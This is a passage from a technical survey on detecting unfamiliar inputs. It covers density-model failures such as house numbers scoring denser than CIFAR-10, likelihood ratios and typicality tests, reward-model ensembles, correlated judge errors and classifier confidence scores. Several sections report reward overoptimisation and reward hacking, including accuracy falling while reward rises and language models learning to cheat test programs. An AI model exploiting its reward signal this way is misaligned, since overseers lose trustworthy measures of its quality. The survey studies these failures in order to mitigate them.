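| Image encoder, which turns an image into a state | Recorded images | A familiar scene with a new background colour |
| World model | Recorded states and actions | A familiar state combined with an action that nobody took there |
| Value function | States from which rollouts or records continue | A state that rollouts reach only at the last step |

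Anyone who calls a state "off-manifold" or "unsupported" has to say which component's data they mean. Otherwise, after any failure, someone could find a component for which the state is unusual.

Maes and colleagues' colour tests show a failure that begins in the encoder. Changing the background colour on Push-T reduced one system's success from 50.8% to 6%, although the physics stayed the same. The planner did not search for the unfamiliar image, so this failure is evidence that unfamiliar inputs harm performance, but not that planners search for them.

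Longer rollouts let the value function train on more states, but they take the world model farther from recorded data. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) reports that errors build up in the value estimates when rollouts are short and in the world model when they are long.

Ni and colleagues found that the benefits of longer rollouts can outweigh their drawbacks. For a rollout of H steps, the training target is the sum of H discounted predicted rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, an error in that estimate shrinks to 95% of its size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Overestimating the value of the last state therefore has little effect on the target when the rollout is long.

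One method limits compounding error by training several world models and stopping each rollout when the models disagree too much about the next step, instead of subtracting the disagreement from the reward. Rollouts typically lasted 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as leading methods that penalise or avoid unfamiliar actions, while versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

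## Can density models tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones?

All four failures would be less dangerous if a system could recognise an unfamiliar input before relying on a network's output for it. An obvious approach is to fit a density model p(x) to the training data and treat low-density inputs as unfamiliar. Developers can then reject such an input, lower its score during a search, or repair it by moving it to a nearby point of higher density. The idea of rejecting low-density inputs dates back to at least 1994, and it became practical for images once neural networks could learn good density models.

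### House numbers denser than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that the method can fail badly. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. A normalizing flow is a reversible network that turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers with a simple, known distribution. The image's density is the density of that list multiplied by the factor by which the network expands volume around the image.

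They then gave the model photographs of house numbers from SVHN, a collection it had not been trained on. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

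A detector that rejects low-density images would therefore reject the familiar photographs first. When Kamkari and colleagues repeated the comparison with a flow, the detector's AUROC was 0.063, far worse than chance. Rejecting high-density images instead would not help in general, because a flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower densities, and the original rule then has an AUROC of 0.987.

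Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two other kinds of density model. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and house numbers had the higher density throughout training. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" attributes the higher density of house-number images to their lying "inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the pixels of house-number images vary less around those averages. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey, which reduces the variation further, raised the density of both kinds of image. For a simplified flow, an approximate calculation predicted that house-number images would have the higher density whatever the flow's parameters.

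Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, make this more general. If images come from a source Q and the model's distribution is P, then

average of log p(x) = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

The first term falls as Q differs more from P. The second is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out Q is and does not depend on the model. A narrow source can therefore have a high average density even if it differs a lot from the training data. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the first term lowers the narrow distribution's average by 1.81 nats, but the second raises it by 2.30.

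### High density with little probability

Although house numbers have such high densities, images sampled from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compare this to a normal distribution in many dimensions. If the standard deviation is 1 in each of d dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away from it. For d = 3,072, that distance is about 55, and the density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times lower than at the centre. Samples still fall there because the volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹, so there is far more space at that distance than near the centre.

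Kamkari and colleagues use a simpler example to show how unfamiliar data can have a high density. Suppose a density model in three dimensions is a mixture of two normal distributions whose centres are far apart. The main one describes the data and has widths (σ, σ, ε), so it looks like a thin sheet. The other is a stray component with weight δ and widths (ε, σ, ε), so it looks like a thin rod. The density at the centre of each component is its weight divided by the product of its widths, times a constant that is the same for both. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, and leaving out the constant, the densities are

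- data: 0.999 / (1 × 1 × 0.0001) ≈ 10,000
- stray component: 0.001 / (0.0001 × 1 × 0.0001) = 100,000

The centre of the stray component is ten times denser, although only one sample in a thousand comes from that component. If δ is 10⁻¹² and ε is 10⁻¹⁴, the centre is 100 times denser, but only one sample in a trillion comes from the component.

Training does little to remove such a component, because giving it a weight of 0.001 lowers the log density of every real data point by only about 0.001 nats. The model therefore scores almost perfectly on the training objective but ranks the two regions incorrectly by familiarity.

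The example also suggests why the problem usually disappears when the familiar and unfamiliar datasets are swapped. The stray component can be so dense because it is wide in only one direction, so it takes up very little volume. If it were as wide as the data in every direction, it would need a large weight to reach a high density, and the model would often generate samples from it. Kamkari and colleagues argue that house numbers likewise have a lower intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10 photographs.

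This doesn't explain why the stray density falls on house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that flows mostly learn fine-scale patterns and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which very different photographs can share. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a similar cause in a model trained on small pictures of clothing. An image's log density correlated at 0.85 with the share of its pixels that were black background. Handwritten digits have a lot of black background, so they scored higher than clothes.

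Some researchers blame poor fit instead, but it can't be the whole explanation. If no house number could ever occur in CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. But Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to its own samples, which by definition fit the model perfectly.

### The choice of coordinates

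A density also depends on how one measures volume. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. One can describe the same square by its side s, its area s² or the reciprocal 1/s, and each description gives a different density:

| Description | Density of a square with side 0.1 | Density of a square with side 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 | 1 |
| Area | 5 | 0.56 |
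| Reciprocal of the side | 0.01 | 0.81 |

All three densities are exactly correct, but a detector that rejects low densities would reject large squares if it used areas and small ones if it used reciprocals. If it used side lengths, it would have no reason to reject either.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that for almost any distribution, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking by density. This holds whenever the density is positive throughout a region without holes or dents. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing the true density is therefore not enough to decide which inputs are abnormal.

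Pixel values depend on the camera's sensor, the image processing and how the picture was shrunk. People don't normally choose these to mislead a detector, but nobody chose them to make density a good measure of familiarity. Density in pixel coordinates still separates some collections of images almost perfectly, but the theorem shows that any success depends on an assumption about the coordinates that users of the method rarely state.

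### Better models can be worse detectors

Density models that fit familiar data better are not always better at detecting unfamiliar data, which suggests that poor fit is not the main problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with several examples. In the simplest, familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The perfect model of the familiar data is centred on 0, and its density separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but it reaches about 0.92 because its density falls steadily from left to right, which ranks the points in the best possible order.

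They found the same conflict in real networks. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to a classifier's internal features for ImageNet photographs, then deliberately made the fit less accurate. Detection of unfamiliar photographs improved steadily as the fit got worse. Among flows of different sizes trained on pictures of faces, the worst-fitting models were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, but beyond a certain point, detection got worse as the fit improved. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures.

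Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, report that flows stopped early in training mostly detected unfamiliar images as well as fully trained flows did, or better. They judged each image by how much training on it would change the model's parameters, rather than by its density.

Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the conflict. Deciding whether an input is unfamiliar requires comparing its density among familiar inputs with its density among unfamiliar ones, and p(x) gives only the first. Density can also reflect fine detail that is irrelevant to the decision. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that accurately learns how common each breed is will rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, which doesn't help to detect aeroplanes.

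### Three repairs and what they assume

The first repair replaces density with typicality. Since samples from a high-dimensional distribution rarely have the highest density, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reject inputs whose density is unusual in either direction. They accept a batch of M inputs if

| −(1/M) · Σ log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data and ε is a tolerance that they set using held-out data. A model trained on CIFAR-10 then flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of batches of familiar photographs.

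The test assumes that unfamiliar inputs have a different average density from familiar ones, which is not always true. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, and the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a flow trained on faces, the average density of CIFAR photographs was closer to the training average than that of new face pictures, so any tolerance that accepted the new faces would also accept the CIFAR photographs. The test also needs batches, which is a serious limitation because an attacker can send a classifier a single image.

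The choice of what counts as typical is also somewhat arbitrary. Li and colleagues return to the normal distribution in many dimensions. Its centre point is extremely atypical in its distance from the centre, but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples.

The second repair is a likelihood ratio, which compares two density models:

score = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

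Here p₀ is a background model, meant to capture what familiar and unfamiliar inputs have in common. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on the same images as p, after randomly replacing some of the pixel values, usually 10 to 20%. This destroys shapes but preserves general properties such as the amount of plain background. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels out of the score. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy term also cancels out, because it is the same for both models. The ratio also stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates.

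For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. Ren and colleagues also tested it on a more practical problem. They trained a model on DNA fragments from ten known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes that biologists discovered after 2016. The improvement there was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755.

Zhang and Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is the right tool, not just a workaround. By a classical theorem in statistics, no other test separates two known distributions better. But nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so p₀ is a guess at it. On this view, density alone is also a likelihood ratio that assumes unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Another version of the ratio estimates p₀ from how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the image, which corrects for the high densities of simple images.

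The third repair, from Kamkari and colleagues, adds the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the learned distribution extends around an image. Their detector accepts an image only if both its density and this number are high. In the mixture example, it would reject the rod because the rod extends in only one direction. The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images lie on separate manifolds, and that any unfamiliar images with high density have a lower local intrinsic dimension than familiar ones.

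They compared these methods using the same flow for each. The table gives the AUROC:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Density alone | Likelihood ratio | Compression | Density and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.302 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
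| House numbers | Faces | 0.996 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

The likelihood ratio did much worse here than in Ren and colleagues' test, which used a different kind of density model. Both the ratio and the compression method also detected unfamiliar inputs poorly in the last two rows, where density alone was nearly perfect. Researchers had not noticed this problem because earlier comparisons often left out such easy cases.

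Adding dimension avoided that loss, but an AUROC of 0.655 for faces is still poor. The figures in the last column are also somewhat optimistic, because the detector has two thresholds and its AUROC is calculated using the best pair for each false-alarm rate. A developer could not choose those pairs without examples of the unfamiliar images.

Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, for instance in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the existing repairs for reducing everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the response of every part of the model but judges batches of inputs instead of single ones. According to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), generative models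 still detect unfamiliar inputs less well than dedicated discriminative models, which learn to tell classes apart.

### Moving an input back towards the data

A density model can also guide a search. If a designer looks for the x that maximises

f(x) + λ · log p(x)

then the second term should keep the search near the data. But the flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives its highest densities to images of one flat colour. Replacing an average photograph with such an image raises log p(x) by about 6,100 nats. With a large λ, the search therefore tends towards blank images, and with a small λ, it may still exploit errors in f. The penalty does discourage static and other inputs with very low density, so it can remove some failures without keeping the search among realistic images.

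Purification has the same weakness if it goes too far. It tries to repair a possibly altered image before it goes to a classifier, either by changing the image step by step to raise its density or by adding noise and using a diffusion model to remove it. Luo and colleagues used the second method to correct steered activations. Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the object in the picture, so it has to stop well before the image reaches the highest density nearby.

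The added noise usually can't drown out the attack. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the image moves a distance of 1.74. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image farther overall, about 5.5, but typically by only 0.1 along the attack's direction, which is too little to cancel most of the attack. Purification therefore works only if the generative model treats the remaining pattern as implausible and replaces it with more natural detail. It may not do this if the pattern is a faint texture that also appears in real photographs of another class.

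Purification also does little for unfamiliar inputs that the generative model reconstructs well. When Li and colleagues added noise to pictures of textures, a Diffusion Transformer trained only on ImageNet often restored them accurately. Purification would leave such an image almost unchanged, so the classifier would still receive an input unlike its training data. Defences of this kind also often become much weaker against attacks designed to get past them.

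### Fluent text

Language models assign probabilities to texts, and since texts are discrete, these are true probabilities rather than densities. This removes the problem of measuring volume, but Le Lan and Dinh note that the probabilities still depend on an arbitrary choice of how to divide text into tokens. Long texts also have lower probabilities than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so a detector usually has to use the average per token. Text that repeats endlessly then scores very well, as images of a single flat colour do.

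Such a detector should easily catch optimised gibberish that a reward model wrongly scored highly, since almost no one writes like that. But it is unlikely to flag flattery, a legal answer without its caveats or a clearly worded request for help with fraud, because these are fluent and a good language model will assign their words about the same probability as words in harmless text. A likelihood ratio could separate them from harmless text if p₀ came from a model trained on harmful text, but it would then be detecting known kinds of harm rather than unfamiliarity.

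## Can ensembles tell when their members are all wrong?

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. Developers give them all the same input and compare their answers, so they don't need a separate density model to look for unfamiliar inputs. Near the data, training pushes every network towards the right answer, so they agree. Far from the data, nothing makes them agree, so a wide spread of answers should mean that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers call this spread ensemble disagreement and use it to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data.

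Two earlier examples show when disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals their errors and when it doesn't. Suppose five copies of the model f(x, z) = ax + b + cz learn from data in which z is always 0. Training never changes c, so each copy keeps its random initial value of c. The five predictions therefore spread apart as z moves away from 0, which correctly indicates that they are unreliable there.

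Now suppose five models each fit a straight line to the curve 2x − x² between 0 and 1. They all arrive at nearly the same line, x + 1/6, so at x = 4 they all predict about 4.17, when the true value is −8. This input is unfamiliar too, but the models agree because they are all straight lines and so make the same error. If one of the five were a quadratic, it would predict −8, and its disagreement with the others would reveal the error.

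### Combining reward models

Developers can combine the scores of several reward models by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus λ times their variance. Suppose five reward models give response A the scores 9, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and response B the scores 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3:

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Minimum | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.8 | 3.5 |

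The mean ranks A above B because one reward model scores A very highly. The other two rules rank B first. Both are pessimistic because they lower the estimate when the reward models disagree.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judgement. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same comparisons and differing only in their random seeds. In some runs the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

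With best-of-N, for N up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when some labels were wrong. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but those that used the mean score did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also took a small penalty on KL divergence. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the responses.

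Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, training therefore moved the language model towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, as the common-cause view predicts.

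However, the deliberate mislabelling was random, so this experiment, like others with a gold model, left out any consistent human bias that all five reward models could learn. In a similar set-up, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models. Much of the benefit of an ensemble may therefore come from averaging out chance differences between output layers.

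Eisenstein and colleagues combined the reward models described earlier, trained on human preferences, into two kinds of ensemble. In one, all five members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the later training on preferences. In the other, each member also had a different pretraining seed. They used the ensemble's mean score to choose the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare it with an ordinary summary. The chosen summary won 90% of comparisons with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with only different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single reward model. Other ways of combining the members' scores gave similar results.

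The larger reward model had trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. A language model judge that had never trained on those preferences found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made responses worse.

Some faults survived in every member:

- Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing lists from about 8% to about 50%.
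- Training for better summaries doubled their length and the amount of text they copied from the original.
- Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims contains fewer errors.

Lists were about equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in the data, so the reward models did not simply copy a human preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolated in the same wrong way, as the five straight lines do. The summaries are less clear-cut, because people did slightly prefer longer ones and training exaggerated this preference.

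An ensemble can improve the average result without identifying which scores are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement identifies errors. They trained ensembles on labels from another model whose exact probabilities they knew, so they could measure the error on each pair of summaries. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variance. In a separate experiment, requesting human labels for the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most worked no better than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving attribute these results to all the members starting from the same pretrained model. Disagreement might be more informative about responses optimised against the ensemble, which these summaries were not.

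### The errors that averaging leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can achieve when its members make similar mistakes. Their analysis covers any judge that gives a response a numerical score, whether a reward model or a language model with grading instructions. Leaving out constants that affect all responses to a prompt equally, judge j's score is

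score = quality + eⱼ

Suppose each judge's error eⱼ has mean 0 and variance σ², and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of ρ. For J judges,

variance of the mean score's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance among the J scores for one response.

With J = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the error variance is 0.68σ² and the expected disagreement is 0.32σ². The mean of n independent judges has an error variance of σ²/n, so these five judges have the same error variance as about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 0.6σ², which corresponds to about 1.7 independent judges.

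The two quantities always add up to σ². So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate mean. Disagreement measures the part of the error that differs between judges, most of which averaging removes anyway.

Whether disagreement works as a warning depends on which part of the error grows on unfamiliar inputs. In the example, each judge's error can be split into a shared part with variance 0.6σ² and an individual part with variance 0.4σ². If both parts grow as responses become less familiar, disagreement rises with the error, but if only the shared part grows, the mean becomes less accurate while disagreement stays the same.

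No statistic calculated from the judges' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. Suppose five judges score a response 8, 8, 7, 8 and 9. Its quality might be 8, with errors of 0, 0, −1, 0 and 1, or it might be 3, with errors of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 6. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is too. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, adding an amount to a response's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Finding a shared error therefore takes outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

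Outside evidence can also mislead. If researchers compare all the judges with one imperfect measure of quality, noise in that measure looks exactly like an error that the judges share. Combining two measures with unrelated errors would avoid this because the noise cancels, but such measures are hard to find. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab kept out of their ensembles had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two sound measures of quality should correlate positively, so at least one of these models was a poor guide on the open-ended prompts.

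### How search uses what is left

Suppose a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors have light enough tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its quality by at most

√(2v · ln K)

on average. The table applies this bound to one judge, to the five correlated judges above and to five independent judges, in units of σ:

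| Responses drawn (K) | One judge | Five judges, ρ = 0.6 | Five independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

Having 100,000 times as many responses multiplies the bound by only about 2.4. But five correlated judges lower it by just 18% compared with one judge, while five independent judges lower it by 55%. The bound is only an upper limit. If the errors are normal and independent across responses, the largest error among K responses approaches the bound as K grows, but the winner's error can be smaller because good quality also helps a response win.

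The bound assumes that the errors stay equally well behaved throughout the search. Best-of-N draws all its candidates from one fixed distribution, so developers can check this assumption beforehand. Reinforcement learning changes the responses during training, and the errors may grow as they change. Afrin and Shihab say that their guarantee does not cover training in which this happens, which is the case that matters most for the common-cause view.

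Four real reward models, from three model families, were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, whose own noise would count as shared error.

In a further test, five reward models chose among 32 attempted answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. On average, they picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did. No other rule for combining their scores, including taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement, reliably led to better choices than the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak (only 3% were correct), so this test provides little evidence about stronger models.

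### Judges from different companies

If shared pretraining makes reward models make similar errors, a natural remedy is to combine models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies. Each model classified pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

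The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise this number above 2.6. On 1,000 items, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

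All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (about 9%) were wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the 100 people were divided on many items. But Kohli found that this kind of difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between 72% and 94%.

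The same problem occurs in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Independent judges may therefore be hardest to find among the most accurate models.

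In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

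These three studies measured errors on fixed sets of questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a mixed ensemble under optimisation. It trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used the average approval of four evaluators as the reward. The evaluators came from four model families, and one was the model being trained. The average reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

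### When disagreement marks the wrong places

Planners can use disagreement among world models as a penalty, as *MOPO* and related methods do with their estimates of uncertainty. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this on a simulated robot crossing an arena 10 metres on a side, with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot could sense distances in 32 directions but could not directly observe how the obstacles were moving. At each step, the planner compared 50 sequences of actions and chose the one with the lowest value of

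distance to goal + λ · risk

Wang kept the planner and the world model the same and changed only the measure of risk. One measure was the disagreement among three world models. Another was a small network that Wang had trained on about 50,000 past steps to predict collisions. A third used the distance from the planned path to the nearest obstacle that the robot could see. The table shows how many of 200 runs ended in a collision:

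| Weight on risk (λ) | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement seems to have made the robot less safe. Wang's explanation is that disagreement was a poor guide to danger. Over about 50,000 visited states, its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative, because the world models could predict an obstacle's path quite well once the robot had seen it. Disagreement was higher in open areas with little training data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow passages, where collisions are more likely.

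The rise from 26% to 34% is weaker evidence than the success of the collision predictor. Wang gives no significance test, and if the two conditions were independent samples of 200 runs each, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The 26% starting point also doesn't match the collision rate of any of the four world models in Wang's main comparison, whose rates ranged from 12% to 38%.

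Without the risk term, the planner's formula contains nothing about collisions, so a planner could correctly predict that a path runs into an obstacle and still choose it. The disagreement penalty had to make up for this missing part of the goal, which it wasn't meant to do. The experiment is good evidence that a familiar place can be dangerous, but it is a weak test of whether disagreement can detect a world model's mistakes.

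Wang limits the claim to tasks in which the robot cannot see everything that matters and a small change of course can cause a sudden failure. Wang notes that such penalties work better in tasks with smooth motion and full information. Ni and colleagues also used disagreement successfully, but only to decide when to stop a rollout, which left the agent's goal unchanged.

### Where ensembles help, and how to make them more diverse

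Ensembles work best when their members' errors are random. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly an average of reward models converges if each is drawn independently from the same distribution of approximations to the true reward. Reward models from separate training runs would be an example. Adding models brings the average closer to the true reward if the distribution is centred on it. But if the models all tend to overrate lists, the average will too, however many are added.

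In Sims and colleagues' experiments, taking the lowest of several estimates kept value estimates from exploding because each value function's uncorrected estimates depended partly on its own random starting weights.

Changing the random seed varies only some of the possible sources of error. The survey *neural uncertainty estimation for alignment* explains that an ensemble's spread measures how much the answer varies under one training procedure, not uncertainty about whether that procedure was right. It recommends mixing architectures, since architecture strongly affects how a network extrapolates, but says researchers rarely do this. Pretraining members separately also helps, but it takes far more compute than fine-tuning them separately, and the members in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments still drew on the same collection of web text.

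A less accurate judge can be a better addition to an ensemble if its errors are more independent. Suppose a judge has an error variance of 1. Averaging its scores with those of an equally accurate judge gives an error variance of 0.9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging them with those of a judge whose errors are independent but have twice the variance gives 0.75.

The most promising sources of evidence to combine with a learned judge are therefore ones that work differently, such as a program that checks the final answer, a distance sensor or a person who looks at a sample of responses. Each can fail, and language models do learn to cheat test programs, but these sources are less likely to fail in the same places as a reward model.

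Developers can also measure the correlation of errors directly, by labelling a sample of the responses that optimisation produced. This is more reliable than assuming that judges with different names are independent, but it can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that bounds how much a search can overstate quality, and tried it with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight one would need about 100,000 pairs.

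## Can one model's own signals reveal an unfamiliar input?

Ensembles and density models require developers to train extra networks. It is cheaper to look for warning signs in the network they already have. A classifier turns an image into a vector of features, which are the activations of its second-to-last layer. Its last layer then computes a number called a logit for each label, and the softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

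p(k) = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Developers can compute a warning score from either the logits or the features.

### Confidence and distance

The simplest score is the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its most likely label. Entropy, −Σ p(k) ln p(k), takes every label into account and is highest when all are equally likely. Developers treat low confidence or high entropy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

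Both scores ignore the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 79%, and so do logits of 12, 10 and 10. The energy score keeps this information:

energy = −ln Σ e^(zⱼ)

The smaller logits have an energy of −2.2 and the larger ones −12.2. Familiar inputs tend to produce large logits, so high energy suggests that an input is unfamiliar.

The usual score based on features is the squared Mahalanobis distance of an image's features h from the nearest class:

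distance = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is the formula given earlier for reward models, except that μ_c is the average for one class, c, and Σ covers only the variation within classes.

Miao and colleagues give a reason to expect such distances to work for reward models. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the features and the weights are wrong by Δ, so the error on a response is Δᵀh. If the average squared error on ordinary responses is at most B, then

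|Δᵀh| ≤ √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where Σ is now the average of hhᵀ over ordinary responses. With √B = 0.1, a response at distance 3 has an error of at most 0.3, and one at distance 30 may have an error of 3. But this holds only if true quality is also a weighted sum of the same features. If the features leave out something that matters, a response at a small distance can still have a large error.

### Dogs among the cats

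Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure the wrong thing, because they don't show whether the input came from a different source. Distance shows whether the features are unusual, and confidence shows how clearly one known label fits.

A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

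Confidence can also be low on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used scores based on the logits to distinguish such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

They also tested 14 ImageNet networks on three collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Using confidence, entropy, energy or the highest logit each led to accepting more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. A language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, no better than accepting 95% of all inputs at random. This may be less serious because the caption pairs involved the same task and labels, and the network may have classified many of them correctly.

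### How much the features contain

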